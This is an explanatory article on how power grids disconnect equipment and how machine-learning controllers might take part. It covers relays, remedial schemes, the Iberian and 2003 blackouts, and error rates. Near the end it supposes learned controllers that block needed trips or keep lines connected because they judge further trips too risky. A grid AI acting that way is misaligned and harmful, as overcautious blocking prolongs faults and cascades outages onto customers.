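# Machine-learning control of protective disconnection in power grids: failure modes and safety assurance

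## How a power grid disconnects its own equipment

An electric power grid carries electricity from generators to customers through lines, transformers and substations, and it protects this equipment mainly by switching it off. When lightning strikes a line or a tree touches it, an automatic device opens a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt very large currents. This disconnects the damaged section while the rest of the network keeps running. In a more serious emergency, automation may deliberately black out a few districts to prevent a blackout across the whole region. The devices apply rules that engineers wrote beforehand, often within a tenth of a second, without waiting for an operator to decide.

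Wind, solar and battery plants are making some of those rules harder to write, because they feed the grid through power electronics and sit in places where power once flowed in only one direction. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharp rise since 2018 in research on using machine learning to find the rules in data instead. Whether a grid company should let such a rule open breakers depends a good deal on what the existing automation does and how quickly it must act.

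### One short circuit, step by step

Take a 345-kilovolt line in the United States during a thunderstorm. Lightning strikes one of its three conductors, or phases, and an arc jumps across an insulator to the steel tower. Current now has a path to earth that it should not have, which is what engineers mean by a fault. The current climbs to several times its normal value within a fraction of a cycle, and the voltage near the arc sags. (A cycle is one full swing of the alternating current, 16.7 milliseconds on a 60-hertz American grid and 20 on a 50-hertz European or Chinese one. Protection engineers count in cycles.)

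At each end of the line, instrument transformers scale the current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle, and a protective relay samples them. A modern relay is a small industrial computer that calculates a few quantities from the samples and compares them with settings chosen by an engineer. If the quantities cross those settings, the relay sends a trip, which is an order to open the breaker. Detection usually takes one or two cycles of the alternating current, but it can be faster. *10毫秒决断，电网如何守护万家灯火？* (央视新闻, China's state television news, 2026) credits the engineer Shen Guorong with a principle, proposed in 1981, that brought detection time under 10 milliseconds. After the trip, the breaker needs another two or three cycles, because its contacts must part and the arc between them goes out only when the current next passes through zero.

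*Cybersecurity for Distance Relay Protection* (McDermott, Doty and colleagues, 2020), a report from a US national laboratory, gives a time of about 5 cycles (83 milliseconds) for the whole sequence, or about 3 cycles with the fastest equipment. Both ends of the line have to open, because an end left closed would keep feeding the arc.

Faults must be cleared quickly because the rotors of nearby generators speed up while the arc burns. The line carries less power away from the generators, but their turbines keep driving them as hard as before. If the fault lasts longer than the critical clearing time, the rotors fall out of step with the rest of the grid. McDermott and colleagues simulated one generator in a synthetic 2,000-node model of the Texas grid. The rotor's first swing reached 12.5 degrees when the fault was cleared in 5 cycles and 27.2 degrees when clearing took 25 cycles, which left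 the generator barely stable. Slow clearing also strains transformers and gives a burning branch more time to start a wildfire.

The automation then tries to reconnect the line. Up to 90 percent of faults are temporary, according to the same report, because the arc goes out and the air insulates again once the line is dead. The breaker can reclose after as little as 12 cycles, a fifth of a second. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), from the relaying committee (PSRC) of the engineering society IEEE, gives a typical pause of 30 to 50 cycles when only the faulted phase opened. If the fault is still there, the relay trips again, and after a preset number of attempts the line stays out until a crew repairs it.

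### Three ways to recognise a fault

Overcurrent protection is the oldest and simplest method. The relay trips when the current exceeds a set value, often after a delay that shortens as the current rises. A directional version also checks which way the current flows, so that the relay ignores faults behind it. The weakness of overcurrent protection is that fault current depends on which generators are running, and some faults draw very little current. For example, a broken conductor lying on dry ground may draw less current than the normal evening load.

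Distance protection divides the measured voltage by the measured current. The result, the impedance Z = V/I, grows with the length of wire between the relay and the fault, so it gives a rough measure of the distance to the fault. If a 100-kilometre line has an impedance of 30 ohms, a reading of 15 ohms puts the fault near the middle. Engineers set the relay to trip at once for readings up to about 80 percent of the line's impedance (Zone 1). They leave a margin because measurement error could make a fault on the next line appear to be on this one. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line and reaches somewhat beyond it, with a total clearing time of around 25 cycles. Zone 3 reaches further and takes 60 to 90 cycles to clear a fault.

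Differential protection compares the current entering a line or transformer with the current leaving it. In healthy equipment the two match, apart from small losses, and a mismatch means that current is escaping in between. The method needs no voltage measurement, and the slow power swings that can cause a distance relay to operate wrongly do not affect it. When the two ends are far apart, however, it needs a fast communication channel with accurate timing. McDermott and colleagues calculate that one extra millisecond of uncorrected delay on a 60-hertz line shifts one waveform by 21.6 degrees relative to the other, which makes two equal currents appear to differ by 37 percent.

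### Selectivity and backup

Zone delays help protection disconnect only the faulted equipment, a property called selectivity. Suppose a fault lies just beyond the substation at the far end of a line, on the next line along. The first line's relay detects it in Zone 2, and the next line's own relay detects it in Zone 1. If the first relay did not wait, both lines would be disconnected instead of one. Without communication between substations, engineers rely on this delay for selectivity. Where the relays at the two ends of a line can signal each other, they can confirm that the fault is between them and skip the Zone 2 delay. Utilities widely use such schemes on the highest-voltage American lines.

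The longer delays also provide backup. If the next line's relay or breaker fails, the first relay trips when its timer runs out, though this disconnects a healthy line. Ideally, the highest-voltage lines also have duplicate sensors, duplicate communication channels, relays from different manufacturers running different algorithms, and a separate scheme that opens the neighbouring breakers if one sticks. McDermott and colleagues advise against using the same product for both primary and backup protection, since one hidden flaw could then disable both. At 138 kilovolts and below, utilities often use less redundancy.

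### Security against dependability

A relay can trip when it should not (a false trip) or fail to trip when a fault requires it (a missed trip). Protection engineers call the ability to avoid false trips "security" and the ability to avoid missed trips "dependability". Security in this sense does not refer to cybersecurity.

A relay that trips above a single current threshold may have to either miss some faults or disconnect a healthy line. Suppose a line carries up to 900 amperes of ordinary load, most faults on it draw thousands, and a fault through dry soil draws 700. A relay set to trip above 1,000 amperes will never disconnect the line because of ordinary load, but it will miss the dry-soil fault. A setting of 600 amperes catches that fault but also disconnects the line whenever the load exceeds 600, perhaps on a hot afternoon when neighbouring lines have the least spare capacity. No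 setting handles both cases correctly, because this relay can't distinguish 700 amperes of fault current from 700 amperes of load.

Put more generally, for a threshold θ on a measured current I:

- dependability is the probability that I > θ, given a fault;
- security is the probability that I ≤ θ, given no fault.

Raising a relay's current threshold θ either reduces dependability, the probability that it trips during a fault, or leaves it unchanged. It also either increases security, the probability that it does not trip when there is no fault, or leaves it unchanged. If the ranges of current with and without a fault do not overlap, a threshold between them makes both probabilities 1, which is why simple relays have served so well. If the ranges overlap, the engineer can measure a quantity that separates the two cases better, such as impedance or a current difference, or can wait to see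 whether the disturbance passes. Waiting delays the trip, so PSRC treats the problem as a three-way trade-off between security, dependability and speed.

Utilities tend to shift back and forth between reducing missed faults and reducing false trips. Pond, Lu and Mack, engineers at the utility National Grid and at a relay manufacturer, describe how a utility makes a relay more sensitive after it misses a fault, then is tempted to undo the change when the line trips needlessly after some quiet years. Backup relays also affect this trade-off, because two relays that can each trip the breaker miss fewer faults than one but create two chances of a false trip.

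### Three layers of defence

The protection described so far covers individual pieces of equipment and forms the first layer. Chinese engineers describe three lines of defence: relays isolate the fault, a second layer quickly rebalances generation and load, and a third splits the grid in extreme conditions to save most of it. 央视新闻 reports that the first line stops the great majority of faults and the third rarely acts. Other countries divide the layers slightly differently, but their grids have the same functions.

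The second layer consists largely of remedial action schemes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, defines these in *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014) as schemes that detect predetermined conditions and automatically take corrective action, such as disconnecting generators or customers. The definition excludes ordinary fault protection and reclosing.

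The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming has depended on such a scheme since the 1970s. Its lines to the west may carry 2,400 megawatts, now including power from newer wind farms. If one of those lines fails at full flow, the plant has to shed generation almost immediately or its generators may lose step. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Upgrading PacifiCorp’s Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, explain how the controllers prepare. Every 200 milliseconds they recalculate up to 64 arming levels, each the flow above which a particular contingency would call for a trip. The amount to shed is

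G = K(F − A) − X,

where F is the westward flow, A the arming level, X whatever the scheme has dropped in the last five seconds, and K a factor from a lookup table that is usually one. With a flow of 2,300 megawatts and an arming level of 1,700, losing the line would cost 600 megawatts of generation. The controllers may trip no more than two of the four coal units in one scan, and planners also cap the wind. In the engineers' simulations of the worst outages the grid stayed stable if the coal units tripped within 5 cycles of the start of the fault and the wind farms within 8. Should the scheme fail completely, the plant has to cut its output to 1,300 megawatts.

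*How SCE is Revolutionizing Grid Stability with Centralized Remedial Action Schemes (CRAS)*, by Zhang and Rodriguez, describes central controllers at Southern California Edison that do similar work for many lines at once. Each controller has three computing platforms, and a tripping relay acts only if at least two of them have sent the signal. This voting rule favours security, which means avoiding unnecessary trips.

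The third layer handles trouble that has spread. When generators across a grid supply less power than customers draw, they slow down and the frequency sinks. Relays in many substations measure it locally, and each disconnects its own block of customers at its own set frequency. This is load shedding. For continental Europe, the draft annex to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation establishing a network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016) put the first step at 49 hertz, with 5 percent of total load to go; the code itself became *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017). Controlled islanding, the other last resort, splits a failing grid into parts that can each survive. (Zhang and Rodriguez count it among the actions of a remedial action scheme, so the border between the second and third layers is soft.)

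Both exist because disconnections can cascade, with each one making the next more likely. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, identified generator disconnections among the interacting causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

### How much time each layer has

Reno and Blakely, in *AI-Based Protective Relays for Electric Grid Resiliency*, give an upper bound of about a quarter of a second for protection in general to respond. The time available to the second layer varies much more. *Implementing a Country-Wide Modular Remedial Action Scheme* describes a scheme that has minutes to respond when equipment overheats, but for some threats to voltage or frequency stability its controller has less than 20 milliseconds, not counting the time needed for detection, communication and switching.

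| What acts | On what | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Local relay and breaker | Fault well inside the protected line | 50–83 milliseconds in total |
| Local relay, delayed zones | Fault near the far end, or one that another relay failed to clear | About 0.4 seconds (Zone 2); 1–1.5 seconds (Zone 3) |
| Remedial action scheme, stability | Loss of a major line at high flow | 83 milliseconds for coal units and 133 for wind farms at Jim Bridger |
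| Remedial action scheme, overheating | Line or transformer above its rating | Minutes |
| Load shedding | Frequency below a set value | At most 150 milliseconds per step in Europe, counted from the set value |
| Controlled islanding | Parts of the grid falling out of step | Fractions of a second to seconds |
| Human operator | Slow overloads, drifting voltage | Minutes |

Jim Bridger's scheme has to trip its coal units about as fast as an ordinary relay clears a fault, so the layers differ more reliably in how much of the grid they act on than in how fast they act. Only the human layer is clearly slower. The decisive phase of the Iberian collapse lasted about 90 seconds, and operators were still manually switching the reactors that could have lowered the voltage. This was far too late, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, which summarises the final investigation.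 Operators can still prepare in advance, for instance by arming a scheme before a storm. NERC distinguishes arming from manually starting an action, because an armed scheme acts only if it then detects the condition it was built for.

### Fixed rules and learned ones

Nearly all of this automation is fixed. Engineers wrote the rule and chose the numbers in it, and after a trip they can identify the setting that caused it. A relay that switches between groups of settings for summer, winter or thunderstorms is still fixed, because engineers chose the settings in each group. In a learned controller, a training algorithm has fitted the decision rule to data or simulation.

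Conventional protection already resembles machine learning in some ways. PSRC points out that practically every relay is a classifier, since it computes a feature of the current or voltage and uses a threshold to sort the result into "fault" or "no fault". Jim Bridger's arming equation is a polynomial whose coefficients come from simulation studies, which is somewhat like fitting a model. But planners chose its form, and they can read each coefficient as the sensitivity to a particular flow. Oelhaf and colleagues explain that learned models can use curved boundaries across many measurements and learn features directly from the raw waveform. Those features may have no plain physical meaning.

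PSRC's engineers ask anyone proposing machine learning for protection why a model that uses the same features as the relay would classify better, and why one that uses opaque features should be expected to work where the physics-based method failed. These questions have decent answers in particular cases, especially where no good physical model exists. Reno and Blakely add that in almost every application the events that matter are rare, so the algorithm has little to learn from.

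### Four levels of authority

How much any of this matters depends on what the learned controller can do without anyone's agreement.

At the lowest level, machine learning advises a person. Datta, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*, describe tools that help operators understand the state of a strained grid and decide what to do. Based on the table above, such advice can help only when operators have minutes to respond. Keeping a person involved also doesn't solve every problem. CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

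A controller at the second level changes a relay's settings and leaves the trip decision to the relay. A Colombian utility came close to this when it used an optimiser to propose settings after a blackout in which a 115-kilovolt relay had failed to trip. The optimiser simulated many faults, scored candidate settings and generated better ones from the best, PSRC reports. Its proposal scored 50.2 percent, against 27.8 percent for a conventional solution. Engineers reviewing the proposal then noticed that the instantaneous zone would also respond to some faults at the far substation, so they delayed that zone by 100 milliseconds. If the optimiser had loaded its settings directly, this lapse in selectivity would have gone into service and might have stayed hidden until the next such fault.

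At the third level, the controller permits or blocks another device's action. One relay product already uses a small neural network in a similar role, but for reclosing rather than tripping. After a single phase opens, the two live phases can sustain a weak secondary arc on it, and reclosing before the arc goes out leads to a final trip. The network uses the voltage on the open phase to determine whether the arc has gone out. The relay combines this result with those of conventional algorithms, so an error by the network alone does not necessarily cause a wrong decision. PSRC notes that in one recorded case, detecting the end of the arc could have shortened the wait before reclosing from 1.2 seconds to 0.5. When a trip requires both the conventional relay and the learned controller to agree, the learned controller cannot cause a false trip by itself, but it can prevent a necessary one.

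At the fourth level, the learned controller trips equipment by itself. A false alarm then opens a breaker, and a missed fault continues unless another relay responds to it. The fault detectors in the research literature would operate at this level if a utility connected them directly to a breaker. Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed 119 studies and found that such models often achieve high accuracy on simulated data but are tested too little under real conditions. A detector connected this way would fall in the first row of the table, where the breaker opens before an operator can read the alarm.

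## How unnecessary disconnections grow into blackouts

Most false trips harm nobody. Grid companies normally operate so that the loss of any one line, transformer or generator leaves everything else within its limits, a rule called N-1. If a relay opens a healthy line by mistake when the grid is lightly loaded, neighbouring lines carry the power instead and customers notice nothing. A false trip is dangerous when those lines lack the spare capacity. The extra power can then push a second piece of equipment past its own relay's setting, and the second trip makes a third more likely. Such a cascade can spread through power flows, frequency or voltage, and an action that stops one kind can speed up another.

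### An opened line loads its neighbours

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts from a group of power plants to a city. Each carries 300 megawatts and can carry 400 without overheating. A relay opens line A by mistake. The plants are still generating and the city is still drawing power, so within a fraction of a second lines B and C carry 450 megawatts each. Their conductors heat up, lengthen and sag. After some minutes line B touches a tree, and its relay correctly disconnects it. Line C now carries all 900 megawatts, more than twice its limit, and soon trips as well. The city has lost its whole supply, although the grid had no fault when line A opened.

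In general, n identical lines carrying P megawatts in total can lose k of them without an overload if

P / (n − k) ≤ c,

where c is the limit of one line. For the three lines above, N-1 caps the transfer at 800 megawatts. Say the operator respects the cap and sends 780. Losing line A then leaves 390 megawatts on each of the others, which they can carry indefinitely. But if lightning strikes line A, and the relay on line B responds wrongly to the same fault, line C has to carry 780 megawatts alone. The N-1 margin covers one fault or one false trip, but not both at once. Real lines also differ from each other. Power divides among them roughly in inverse proportion to their impedance, so one line can overload while another has capacity to spare.

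A European incident on 4 July 2025 began in a similar way, when a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic. Generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly, and within a couple of minutes overloads were growing in the transmission grid, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

### A lost generator lowers the frequency

When a generator disconnects, customers go on drawing the same power, and for the first moments the extra energy comes from the spinning rotors of the remaining generators. The rotors slow down, and the frequency falls with them. The initial rate of fall is

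f₀ΔP / (2HS),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost generation and S the rated power of the generators. H is their inertia, expressed as the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotors could supply that rated power. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives an estimate of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal on the day of their blackout. If an isolated grid with an H of 2.5 seconds suddenly lost a tenth of its rated power, its frequency would start to fall by 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 2.5) = 1 hertz per second. It would reach 49 hertz, where European load shedding begins, after about a second unless other plants or batteries responded.

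Low frequency can damage turbines, so generators have relays that disconnect them when it falls too far. Each disconnection removes more supply, which makes the frequency fall faster. Load shedding interrupts this loop by removing demand, but it may also remove some supply, because the same local circuits now often carry rooftop solar power. Because all the generators on a connected grid turn in step, a frequency disturbance spreads across the whole grid, while voltage problems tend to stay local.

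### A lost plant can raise the voltage

The third loop depends on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth as magnetic fields in coils and electric fields in capacitors build up and collapse twice per cycle. This flow, called reactive power, does no useful work, but it affects the voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage, as Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026). A long transmission line does both. The amount it produces depends on the voltage and hardly changes, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A heavily loaded line therefore tends to lower the voltage, and a lightly loaded one can raise it.

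Solar and wind plants can help by absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish plants did so at a fixed power factor, which means in fixed proportion to their output. If P is the output and pf the power factor, the absorption is

Q = P × tan(arccos pf).

A plant producing 500 megawatts at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 100 megavars of reactive power, or about a fifth of its real power output. If an overvoltage relay disconnects the plant, that absorption stops. The lines that carried its output are then less loaded, so they absorb less too. Both effects raise the voltage at the next plant, where another overvoltage relay may be close to its setting.

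Protective disconnections can black out small grids too. ENTSO-E (2026) found that on 18 May 2025, North Macedonia's grid operated above its voltage limit of 420 kilovolts, which led all the transformers between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks to trip, and the country blacked out.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Three weeks earlier, the same kind of overvoltage had blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. An expert panel of 49 people from grid operators and regulators published this final report on 20 March 2026.

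The day was mild and mostly sunny, and wind and solar accounted for about 70 percent of Spain's generation. Bialek counts only 10 conventional power stations supporting the voltage, fewer than normal, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind plants were. Their location mattered because reactive power does not travel well over long distances.

Shortly after noon the grid began to oscillate. The first oscillation, at 0.63 hertz, came from the controls of a power-electronic converter. In the second, at 0.2 hertz, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe. Operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, the large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations died down, but these steps also raised the voltage. At 12:32:00 the 400-kilovolt grid was still below 420 kilovolts, within Spain's upper limit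 of 435.

| Time | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants disconnected or cut output, for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on local grids rose, partly because rooftop solar disconnected | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage | 355 MW |
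| 12:33:16 | Solar plants tripped at two substations near Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants tripped in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Sevilla and Cáceres | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started | |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco tripped on low frequency | |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped | |
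| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France tripped and the collapse was complete | |

The figures for the three main trips, which total 2,010 megawatts, come from the panel's own briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Press accounts often give a larger number. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, for example, reports that more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation was lost in 78 seconds. That total matches the three main trips plus the 208 megawatts from smaller plants and the 317-megawatt rise in net demand, some of which may have been real demand rather than lost generation. Articles from late 2025 also use an earlier factual report's rounded figures of 725 and 930 megawatts for the second and third trips.

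The loop had started before any large plant tripped. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that the plants that reduced their output by 500 megawatts also absorbed about 100 megavars less, because they ran at fixed power factor. Then the Granada transformer tripped, disconnecting several plants that had together been absorbing another 165 megavars, and the voltage jumped again. The Badajoz plants disconnected nineteen seconds later, and more trips followed almost continuously.

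#### Settings below the limits and trips without delay

The relay that tripped at Granada measured voltage on the 220-kilovolt side of the transformer, where the network limit was 245 kilovolts. The 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts, well within the Spanish limit. At the transformer's nominal ratio, that would correspond to about 230 kilovolts on the lower side. Either the actual ratio put the lower side well above 230 or the relay had a low setting, but we can't tell which from these numbers alone. Control rooms mostly monitor the high side, so an operator could see an acceptable voltage while a plant's relay was about to trip.

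Spanish rules left little room for error because they allowed the grid to reach 435 kilovolts but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The panel found that overvoltage settings at some plants were below the required limits. Some relays also tripped immediately, without a time delay that would have let a brief rise pass. It is less certain how much these settings contributed to the collapse. Bialek notes that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the 928-megawatt group, and puts transmission voltages below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18. The October 2025 factual report recorded 435.4 at one Badajoz substation as it tripped, though Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports the panel's warning that the trip may have affected that reading.

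*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) simulated overvoltage relays with different delays on four test grids, including one that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. Each relay tripped if the voltage reached 110 percent of normal and did not fall back below that level before the delay ended. The study covered 549 combinations of a relay and a disturbance that would raise its voltage to that level. With a one-second delay, 255 of them needed no corrective action, because the voltage fell back by itself. With a delay of 20 milliseconds or less, no corrective action could prevent the trip in 6 to 15 combinations on each grid, because the relay acted before even the fastest device could respond.

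In one run on a standard 39-node test grid, the loss of a large load raised the voltage at one plant above the trip value of its relay, which had a delay of 0.16 seconds. Without intervention, the plant tripped and nine more followed. When plants absorbed an extra 48 megavars, the relay reset 28 milliseconds before its timer ran out, and no plant tripped. This result depends on the relay resetting as soon as the voltage drops below the trip value. Many relays reset only after it drops a little further, and a difference of 2 percent can change the amount of reactive power required as much as the delay does.

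A longer delay also increases the risk of damage to insulation and electronics, which overvoltage relays are meant to protect. An early trip is cautious from the plant owner's point of view, because the owner pays for damaged equipment. But a plant that trips stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage at other people's plants.

#### Load shedding that worked and did not help

Between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, load shedding disconnected customers in both countries as the frequency fell. The panel confirmed that the load-shedding schemes worked as required, but they respond to frequency, and the generators were tripping because of high voltage. Disconnecting customers pushed the voltage up further because it removed equipment that absorbs reactive power and reduced the load on the lines. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US electricity research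 institute EPRI, also notes that load shedding can worsen an overvoltage.

Bialek reports that, according to the investigation, keeping customers connected by blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. In the panel's simulations, more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with Europe.

The causes the panel lists include plants operating at fixed power factor, conventional generators that absorbed less reactive power than they should have, reactors that staff had to switch by hand, and the narrow gap between permitted voltages and those that trigger disconnection. The list does not include a learned controller. EPRI's review particularly emphasizes weak voltage control across the Spanish system. Two large Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, so its emphasis calls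 for some caution, although the panel reached a similar view.

Each of the overvoltage relays compared a local voltage with a fixed threshold. Replacing that comparison with a learned model would not have helped by itself, because the model would also have needed information about how much its plant was holding down the voltage elsewhere. A relay at the plant doesn't normally have this information.

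### August 2003: relays that obeyed their settings

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced it to northern Ohio, where three 345-kilovolt lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped between 15:05 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its rated load. The relays correctly disconnected these lines, because each had a real fault. An alarm system at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, and the utility's operators did not realise how weak their grid had become.

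The power shifted onto smaller lines, many of which also failed, and onto another 345-kilovolt line, from Sammis to Star. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected that line too, though it had no fault. A distance relay divides voltage by current, and a low ratio normally means a fault. An overload on a weakened grid also lowers the ratio, because the current rises and the voltage falls. At one and a half times a line's rated current and 85 percent of normal voltage, for example, the ratio is 57 percent of its value at full load. On Sammis–Star the ratio fell into Zone 3, the relay's far-reaching backup zone, and stayed there longer than that zone's time delay, so the relay tripped.

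The relay tripped as its engineers had set it to, but the task force treats this trip as the moment when a local problem in Ohio became a widespread cascade. About three minutes later, zone 3 relays opened two more important Ohio lines. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had disconnected. NERC later required utilities to set relays on important lines so that they do not trip when a line is loaded to 150 percent of its rating at 85 percent of normal voltage.

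The Sammis–Star relay would have passed a test against its own settings, because the mistake was in the range of grid conditions that the engineers had considered. A learned controller could have the same flaw in a less visible form if its training data came mostly from ordinary days and simulated faults, with few examples of a heavily loaded grid at low voltage. Engineers can calculate from a Zone 3 setting how much load will trip the line, but they would have to test a learned controller to find that point.

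### Hidden failures

Some protective relays have defects that have no effect in normal operation, so nobody notices them. When a nearby fault or another trip changes the current or voltage, the defective relay disconnects healthy equipment as well. The engineers Phadke and Thorp called this a hidden failure in the 1990s.

Some lines have a relay at each end that trips quickly when it detects a fault ahead of it, unless the other relay sends a blocking signal to indicate that the fault is outside the line. If the transmitter at the far end breaks, the failure may have no effect for months, until a fault occurs nearby. If lightning then strikes the next line, the first relay detects the fault, receives no blocking signal and opens a healthy line just as its neighbour is also going out of service. In the three-line example, lines A and B could both be lost this way at a transfer that N-1 permits.

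The risk grows with the number of relays that a disturbance reaches. If m relays each have an independent probability h of a hidden failure that this disturbance would expose, the chance of at least one extra trip is

1 − (1 − h)^m.

If ten relays each have a 1 percent probability of disconnecting unnecessarily, the probability that at least one does is 9.6 percent. This assumes that the relays fail independently, which is optimistic. If all ten have the same wrong setting, one disturbance can expose the error in all of them at once, and the same would be true of ten copies of one learned model.

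The low overvoltage settings in Spain were partly a failure of this kind, since they did no harm while the voltage stayed below them. They were not completely hidden, though, because EPRI found that overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected generation and customers in Spain before the blackout. The panel recommended that operators investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation to find wrong settings before a larger disturbance occurs. These investigations are slow, but they use failures that have already happened and would work equally well for a learned controller.

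### How often protection misoperates

North American utilities report every misoperation, meaning any case where a protection system trips when it should not, fails to trip or trips too slowly. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. Its *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations.

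In the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) region, the misoperation rate was nearly 6 percent in 2024, the lowest in six years. Bernhagen writes in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* that MRO projected a similar rate for 2025. NERC's *State of Reliability Overview* (2025) lists continent-wide misoperation rates among the measures that are improving or stable. According to ReliabilityFirst, NERC still considers misoperations a concern because one that occurs during a larger event can make that event much worse.

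In 2013, a NERC task force attributed about 65 percent of misoperations to wrong settings, logic or design, failed relays, or failed communications. Roughly nine in ten misoperations were unnecessary trips, and the rest were missed or slow trips. The proportions may have changed since then, but duplicate relays on important lines would produce this kind of imbalance.

The misoperation rate is calculated only over occasions on which protection operated, so a rate of 6 percent does not mean that a relay is wrong 6 percent of the time. A relay may run for months without operating, and the rate excludes the millions of moments when it correctly did nothing. Studies of machine-learning detectors often include those moments, because they divide a recording into short windows and report the share that the detector classified wrongly.

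Suppose the protection of a line operates five times a year and 6 percent of those operations are misoperations. It then misoperates 0.3 times a year, or about once every three years. Suppose also that a detector classifies one window per cycle on a 60-hertz grid, or about 1.9 billion windows a year. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per window would produce about 190,000 false alarms a year, even though that rate is far lower than 6 percent. Many would come in clusters, and a rule requiring several alarms in a row would remove some of them. Without such a rule, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6 in 10 billion windows to match 0.3 misoperations a year.

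The misoperation rate also has weaknesses as a measure of protection. A stormy year brings more faults and so more correct operations, which can lower the rate even if the number of misoperations stays the same. For example, 60 misoperations are 6 percent of 1,000 operations but 5 percent of 1,200. A trip like the one at Sammis–Star might not count as a misoperation, because NERC counts only failures to operate as intended.

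### When an earlier disconnection would have helped

In the three-line example, the city could have avoided the blackout by disconnecting some demand early. While lines B and C are heating at 450 megawatts each, disconnecting 100 megawatts of demand brings both back to their limit. Once line B has opened, the city has to disconnect 500 megawatts within seconds.

A similar choice arose in the 2003 blackout, which eventually took out about 61,800 megawatts. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star trip could have averted it. There was time to act, since almost 25 minutes passed between the loss of the third large line and the Sammis–Star trip. But somebody, or some automatic scheme, would have had to detect the danger and cause a small blackout that might have turned out to be unnecessary.

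Early disconnection would have been harder to use in Spain. Shedding customers would have raised the voltage, and so would disconnecting the solar plants that were absorbing reactive power. Operators sometimes lower the voltage by switching off lightly loaded lines, mostly at night, but on 28 April they had just reconnected ten lines to damp the oscillations. The panel's recommendations focus on faster voltage control, such as plants that adjust their reactive power to the voltage and reactors that switch on automatically. A controller that had learned from overloads like those of 2003 to shed demand in an emergency would have raised the voltage further.

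One automatic disconnection did help that day. When Iberia fell out of step, relays opened the alternating-current lines to France, which kept the disturbance from spreading into the rest of Europe. France lost about 7 megawatts of demand, and one nuclear plant tripped. The damage could have been far greater if a controller had kept those lines connected because it rated any further trip as too risky.

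### A missed trip can also start a cascade

If a fault lasts beyond the critical clearing time, nearby generators fall out of step and trip. Large loads such as data centres may also disconnect themselves. About 1,500 megawatts of load did so after a fault in July 2024, according to Albustami and colleagues. Meanwhile, backup relays have to clear the fault from further away. Suppose five lines meet at a substation and the relay on one of them fails to trip. If the substation has no backup scheme of its own, relays at the far ends of the other four lines must open them, and the grid loses five lines instead of one.

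Something like this happened in Florida on 26 February 2008. An engineer examining a faulty switch at a substation near Miami had turned off both the main protection and its local backup. A short circuit then lasted about 1.7 seconds, roughly 20 times the normal clearing time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, put the losses at 22 transmission lines, 4,300 megawatts of generation and 3,650 megawatts of customer demand.

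Letting a learned controller block trips whenever the grid is under strain would therefore not make the grid safe. Blocking trips might have kept Sammis–Star in service in 2003, but on a line with a real fault it could cause the same delay in disconnection as in Florida.

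## Machine-learning fault detectors and their measured errors

A relay that distinguished faults from other disturbances more reliably would make fewer false trips and miss fewer faults. Researchers have trained many machine-learning models to make this distinction, but few studies measure how often the model would disconnect healthy equipment and how often it would leave a fault connected, the two error rates a protection engineer most needs to know. Most of the detailed measurements come from one group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, which simulates its faults with one program on a handful of test grids. These results would be more convincing if another group repeated the measurements.

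### Faults that fixed settings handle badly

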